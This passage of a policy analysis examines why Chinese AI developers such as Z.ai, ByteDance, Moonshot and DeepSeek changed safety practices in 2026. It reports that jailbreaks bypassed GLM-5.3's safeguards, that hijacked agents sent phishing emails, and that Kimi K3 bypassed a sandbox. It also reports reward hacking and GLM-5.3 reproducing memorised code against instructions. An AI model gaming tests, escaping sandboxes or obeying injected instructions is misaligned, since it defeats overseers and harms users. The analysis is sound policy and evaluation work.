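That last stage has two precedents. In 2024 the department banned the products of a single company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because of its exposure to Russian state control. In January 2025 it restricted a whole category of technology used in internet-connected vehicles. The article argues for the second approach for AI, with test results determining which models and uses to restrict. It argues that a simple ban would be useless against downloaded weights.

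This plan would do less to change how Chinese developers handle severe risks. The measures it suggests include resistance to jailbreaks and hidden instructions, which a developer can improve, but also a model's "ideological alignment" with a foreign adversary. To pass on ideology, a developer would need a separate model for America because of China's own content rules. The article also calls for stronger chip controls and sanctions to "degrade" Chinese developers. A company that expects punishment whatever its score has little reason to spend money improving it.

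Much of the American industry opposes restrictions. In July, 179 AI companies signed a letter asking the government to preserve access to open-weight models with "proportionate safeguards", and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Supporters of open models can also point to that month's attack on Hugging Face. The company tried to use a closed American model to analyse the intrusion, but the model refused because the requests looked like hacking. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. The incident is a good argument against a ban, though a model that accepts such requests may also help someone carry out an attack.

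Anthropic did not sign the letter. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights and supports safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, but it also wants measures against distillation by Chinese companies. *Regulate, Don’t Ban* objects that such measures could remove Anthropic's main open-weight competitors on the basis of unproven allegations.

The US government may prefer something less formal than either plan. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, predicted that officials would discourage regulated companies from using Chinese models by issuing warnings, such as a Federal Reserve notice about possible hidden flaws. Such warnings might drive customers away from Z.ai or Moonshot, but they would not set a test for either company to pass.

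### What a Hong Kong listing adds

Zhipu and MiniMax took on further obligations when they listed in Hong Kong. A company that sells shares there must describe the main risks to its business in its prospectus, and can be liable if the description is misleading. After listing, it must promptly disclose information likely to significantly affect its share price. It must also report each year on environmental, social and governance matters, including product safety and customer privacy.

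Stock-exchange disclosure rules protect investors from undisclosed risks, but this does not necessarily protect the public from severe harm. A company can state in its prospectus that customers may misuse its models without changing how it tests them. Zhipu listed without a safety framework, so the exchange evidently did not require one.

A stock-exchange listing may matter more when combined with foreign market rules. If the European Commission fined Zhipu or ordered GLM off the EU market, the company would probably have to tell its shareholders, and its market value could fall by far more than any fine. Large investors, such as pension funds, could also ask for a safety framework or the results of dangerous-capability tests before buying shares, and Zhipu's managers would have more reason to answer them than to answer a foreign nonprofit.

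### Leaving a market

A developer that dislikes a country's rules can refuse to serve that country. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, an open-weight video model from 2024, does not apply in the European Union. The licence doesn't show whether the AI Act was the reason, but any developer could use the same clause to avoid the Act.

If a developer's licence clearly excludes European use and a company builds the model into a product for Europe anyway, that company becomes legally responsible for the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The company would have to document a model whose training it never saw, which should deter most businesses. Europeans might then use the model less, but European law would give the developer no reason to test it, and criminals would ignore the licence.

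Chinese developers' departure also hurts the countries that make the rules. LB.ua reports that a leading German technology company has switched from Mistral to Chinese open-source models, and other European businesses would complain if Brussels drove those models away. Beijing may also limit foreign access through its export controls, which would leave European rules with much less influence over Chinese developers.

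Foreign rules therefore have the most influence over companies that sell services abroad, such as Alibaba with its cloud business, and over models that most customers need someone else to host, such as K3. They have less influence over a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, because it needs no host and a developer that gives it away for prestige has little foreign income to lose.

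## Cases in which Chinese developers changed their practice

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu (Z.ai) announced its GLM-5.3 model but held back the weights for about two weeks of safety evaluation. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release. ByteDance, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek made smaller changes that summer and autumn. Supporters of almost every channel could claim credit for at least one of these changes, but the companies have said little about their reasons.

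### What GLM-5.3 could do

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, its June flagship. The improvement came from further training on long software tasks and cyber tasks in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws but did not intend its skill at exploiting them to rise as much as it did.

Z.ai compared the model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.

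| Test | The model's task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known flaw, given a description and the code | Not given | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (two hours) | Turn known flaws into working attacks | 29 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks |

These are Z.ai's own figures, and CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* noted that nobody had independently verified them at launch. Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026) explains that a model can do well on CyberGym without being able to discover unknown flaws or break into a real system unaided, so the CyberGym score is less alarming than it looks. The ExploitBench result matters more for severe risks,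 because the score more than doubled in two months.

Z.ai also used its models to look for flaws in real software, with help from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security teams such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 projects, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Searching other people's software for flaws mainly tests how useful a model is. It doesn't test whether the model's safeguards would stop a criminal from doing the same search, though the article calls this work red-teaming.

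### What Z.ai held back and what it changed

Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use GLM-5.3 from the first day, so the delay applied only to the weights. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. Selected security partners worked with the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks while still helping with bug fixes, teaching and authorised security tests.

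Most of this protection works only while Z.ai runs the model. In its launch post on X, Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

Z.ai published the weights after about two weeks, as promised. Later tests suggest that the safeguards were still weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past them 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its own models closed, so their choice of comparison should be treated with some caution. But the security research firm Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 had refused none of the firm's offensive tasks. The model completed three of 13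 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times).

The two weeks may have been useful despite these results. The version that subscribers used on 14 August may have been even weaker, and the security partners may have had time to fix some flaws in their own software. Comparing the August version with the published weights would show whether Z.ai strengthened the model itself.

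Z.ai also changed its licence. It had published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but the download page for *GLM-5.3* lists a special licence. *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (ilsoftware.it, 2026) reports that this licence requires some companies that host the model for others to pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds a threshold. A large cloud company would probably comply, but a hacker with a rented server has no reason to.

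On 26 August, Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash together with its weights, under the MIT licence, while still holding back the main model's weights. People had already been using Flash on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, where it was listed anonymously as "Ox Alpha". If Flash is much worse at hacking, releasing its weights immediately fits a policy of holding back only dangerous models. If it is nearly as good as the main model, the delay looks more like special treatment for a flagship launch. Flash's scores on the same three cyber tests would help settle this.

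### Why Z.ai waited

The order of events leaves several explanations open.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 June | Z.ai announces GLM-5.2 |
| 7 July | Reuters reports that MOFCOM has met Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance about limits on advanced models |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on GLM-5.2 |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights |
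| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and the delay |
| 26 August | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3-Flash with its weights |
| About 28 August | Target date for GLM-5.3's weights |

Z.ai said it delayed GLM-5.3 because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it needed more testing and stronger controls. The test results support this, since Z.ai had not announced a similar delay for the much weaker GLM-5.2. The attack on Hugging Face a month earlier had also shown what AI agents with such skills could do. But the explanation leaves out why Z.ai thought a delay was the right response, or who persuaded it. In the accounts by CNA and Axios, Z.ai does not mention Seoul, Chinese officials or British testers.

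The Seoul pledge is a weak explanation for the delay. In that 2024 pledge, Zhipu promised to assess severe risks before deployment, and a two-week evaluation fits that promise. But Zhipu had already missed the deadline for a safety framework by 18 months, and outsiders still don't know what test result would have made it withhold GLM-5.3's weights for good. The pledge may have helped employees who wanted a delay to argue for one, but it is less likely to have caused the delay, since it had little visible effect in the previous two years.

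Talks with Chinese officials fit the dates better. Z.ai took part in the July meetings about five weeks before the announcement, and *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported the next day that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be close. A company that expected new limits might want to show that it could manage its own releases. Officials could also have asked for the delay privately.

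There is some evidence that official pressure did not prompt Z.ai's new safeguards. Before the GLM-5.3 launch, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* suggested two signs that the government was limiting open releases: labs that had published their best models switching to closed ones, and open models with government-required limits. Z.ai still published its flagship's weights, and nobody has shown that the safeguards came from an official demand. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers from the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see them as an unacceptable risk. That inference is reasonable for those three models, but officials who accepted K3 might still have worried about GLM-5.3, which by Z.ai's figures is better at building attacks, scoring 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench against K3's 32.2.

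AISI's July finding on GLM-5.2 could also have influenced Z.ai. GLM-5.3 shares a base with GLM-5.2, so a weakness in GLM-5.2 would probably have mattered to the team preparing GLM-5.3. But Z.ai already had a stronger warning in its own scores, and it has not publicly credited AISI. AISI's other work that month was less alarming. In a joint test with its American counterpart, Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks.

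A Chinese test could have had a similar effect. In 2025, CAICT found that most of the coding models it tested, including several of Zhipu's, lacked adequate safeguards against cyber misuse. But Zhipu released GLM-5.2 months after those results became public and announced no safety delay.

The example of American developers explains more of what Z.ai did. In April Anthropic had given trusted defenders early access to its first Mythos model, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai likewise gave security partners early access, announced a large count of vulnerabilities and restricted the most sensitive functions to verified users. It also compared itself with Mythos 5 throughout the launch.

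OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most cyber-capable models and don't publish those models' weights. Z.ai argued instead that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. It announced an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access for defensive work. Z.ai may therefore have borrowed the American companies' method of preparing a release but rejected their reason for keeping a model closed.

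This explanation is compatible with Z.ai also gaining commercially from the delay. The delay drew attention to Z.ai's claim that its model rivalled Mythos. That comparison already had marketing value in China, where the cybersecurity company 360 had claimed in June that its own system matched Mythos. While the weights were on hold, people who wanted GLM-5.3 also had to use Z.ai's service, where coding subscriptions cost $18 to $168 a month.

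Earlier releases had also left a gap between a model's announcement and the publication of its weights. GLM-5.2's weights were not yet available for download when The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) described its announcement, and Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights about ten days after launch. According to Scientific American, Moonshot had so many customers in those first days that it stopped accepting new subscriptions. Z.ai's two-week gap was only slightly longer than Moonshot's, for which Moonshot had given no safety reason.

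But waiting also had disadvantages. Z.ai's investors appeared to like open releases in June, when its shares rose 32.8 per cent in a day after the GLM-5.2 announcement. However, Washington had just ordered the suspension of top American models overseas, as South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* points out, and that may also explain the rise. GLM-5.3 also only tied with Moonshot's K3 on Artificial Analysis's general index of model performance, and K3's weights were already public, so a much longer delay could have sent users to Moonshot.

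Higher scores, the example of American labs and commercial interest together explain the most with the least guesswork. They account for why the delay came with GLM-5.3 rather than GLM-5.2, why it resembled an American release, and why it was short. Official pressure may also have contributed without leaving any public trace. If this reading is right, American labs influenced Z.ai mainly through how they released their own models, which requires no meeting or intermediary.

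Direct criticism had less visible effect. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page and warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably make cyber threats much worse. Z.ai kept to its schedule.

### ByteDance's new department

ByteDance has reportedly formed an AI data and safety department that ranks alongside Seed, its model research group, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department*, 12 August 2026).

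The department grew out of a global data team from 2023, so it seems to be a smaller change in staffing than the title suggests. It reportedly finds, generates and cleans training data, sets standards and checks quality. This work could reduce severe risks, for example if the team removed dangerous biological material from the data, but it could also just produce better chatbots. No reports show that the department tests for dangerous capabilities or can delay a launch.

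A need for better training data is therefore the simplest explanation. But ByteDance had taken part in the July talks with MOFCOM, and Chinese rules on humanlike AI services took effect that month, so it also had reasons to give safety staff more authority. Wang's background fits work on content and user protection better than work on weapons or loss of control. A list of the department's powers would be more informative than its place on an organisation chart.

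The same rules provide a much clearer case of cause and effect. *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots* reports that both companies withdrew humanlike bots in July. Because two competitors made the same change just as a binding rule on such bots took effect, other explanations are unlikely. No case concerning severe risks is nearly as clear, because no Chinese rule on severe risks has yet been as specific.

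### Moonshot's limits on cyber offence

Moonshot had reduced Kimi's offensive cyber abilities by late October, when Concordia AI included the change in its briefing on China's proposed export controls. Ding and Anderson had already grouped it with similar changes by Alibaba and Tencent. Similar changes at three companies at about the same time are better evidence of a common cause than a change at one company.

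The draft, which covers some hacking tools, could be that cause even though it had not become law. Developers start training a model long before they release it, and MOFCOM had consulted leading companies before publishing the draft, so some of them may have known roughly what was coming. But Moonshot was not among the three companies that Reuters named in July, and it had other reasons to be careful. It wanted Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host K3, and researchers had reported in August that the model had bypassed a sandbox at AISI, which might make a cloud company hesitate to host it.

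K3's own cyber results don't explain the change well, because the joint British and American test had found K3 far behind the best closed models at building attacks. Moonshot may have been more worried about its next model's abilities, or about how officials would classify that model.

It also matters whether Moonshot changed the model itself or only blocked requests on its own service. Testing the weights from before and after the change could show which it did.

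### DeepSeek on reward hacking and disclosure

DeepSeek has published work on reward hacking by AI agents, which Concordia AI covered on 15 October. An agent reward hacks when it games the measure of success instead of doing the task, for instance by deleting the tests it was told to make a program pass. People who study loss of control worry about a larger version of this problem, in which a more capable agent could satisfy its measure in ways that nobody wanted or noticed.

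Reward hacking is also an ordinary engineering problem. Customers don't want an agent that fakes its results, and a developer that rewards faked results during training gets a worse model. Z.ai studied reward hacking while training GLM-5.3 for much the same reason, with mixed success. Irregular found that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, so it got correct answers by breaking the rules of the test. The fact that two competitors worked on the problem in the same year suggests a shared technical need more than the influence of a pledge or a dialogue.

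Foreign research may still have contributed, since Chinese engineers read it. The references in DeepSeek's work would show whose methods it used, but not why managers approved the project. This may be one of the easier areas for safety advocates, because a company that fixes reward hacking for its customers also learns something about controlling agents.

DeepSeek's earlier disclosures probably had a different cause, peer review. The 12-page safety report on its R1 model came with a peer-reviewed paper, and a scientific journal can ask for safety information before it publishes. If peer review was the reason, DeepSeek would be expected to disclose less about a model released without it. This is roughly what happened with V4, released in April 2026, for which the Future of Life Institute found no mention of severe-risk tests. The AIIA Commitments applied to both models, so they are less likely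 to explain the difference.

### Cases of no change

DeepSeek signed the AIIA Commitments in December 2024, before it released R1. In 2025 the American government's testing centre evaluated R1 and two later DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware in a simulated environment.

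DeepSeek could easily dismiss this report as political, because the announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary praising American dominance and called Chinese models "adversary AI". But the report's jailbreak figures concern a safeguard that any developer could improve. The Future of Life Institute, which has no national mission, also gave DeepSeek a failing grade in 2026.

The failing grade shows that a company can sign the AIIA Commitments and still have very weak safeguards by foreign standards. It does not show that DeepSeek broke the commitments, which set no pass mark for jailbreaks and don't require a published safety framework. However, Concordia's monitor found that the risk from DeepSeek's models had fallen in some areas after an earlier rise, so DeepSeek may have improved some safeguards without explaining them or adopting a wider policy.

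Cases like this are as important as GLM-5.3 for judging a channel. If ten companies sign a pledge and one later delays a model, anyone who looks only at that company will overestimate the pledge's effect. A channel's effect can also be underestimated, because a company that quietly fixes a flaw after a private warning will appear not to have changed.

### Telling the causes apart

Dates can rule out some causes. Brockman's warning can't have caused a delay that Z.ai had announced three days earlier, and CrowdStrike's October report on the misuse of DeepSeek's model can't have influenced anything Moonshot did in August. But when several possible causes come before a change, their order is weak evidence of which one mattered. A company may also decide on a change weeks before announcing it, so an event that came before the announcement may still have come after the decision.

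Comparing companies can give much better evidence of why a developer changed its practice than timing alone. When Alibaba kept its best model closed in spring 2026, some observers wondered whether the government had told it to. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai then released strong open models, which Transpacifica took as a sign that Alibaba had made a business decision. The comparison is imperfect because officials could have treated Alibaba differently.

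For GLM-5.3, each explanation predicts something different about Z.ai's later releases.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The Seoul pledge | Z.ai publishes a threshold and applies it to every model, including smaller ones such as Flash |
| Chinese officials | Several developers adopt the same limit together, or a later licence condition matches it |
| An outside test | Z.ai fixes the specific weakness that a tester found, and a second test confirms it |
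| The American example | Z.ai changes its release method after American labs change theirs |
| Commercial advantage | Z.ai shortens or drops its delays when a competitor releases first |
| Concern about its own results | Delays depend on the model's cyber scores, even when there is little publicity to gain |

GLM-5.5 should have been a good test, but MOFCOM's registration rule or American limits on overseas computing could delay it for reasons unrelated to a safety evaluation.

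Internal records from Z.ai would be more useful than more dates. The most useful would be a dated account of who proposed the GLM-5.3 delay, what test results they had seen and what would have extended the delay. Companies rarely publish such accounts, and Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings. But its employees have already used GLM-5.3 as an example in their guidance on open-weight releases, so they could add the reasons for the decision without revealing anything useful to a hacker.
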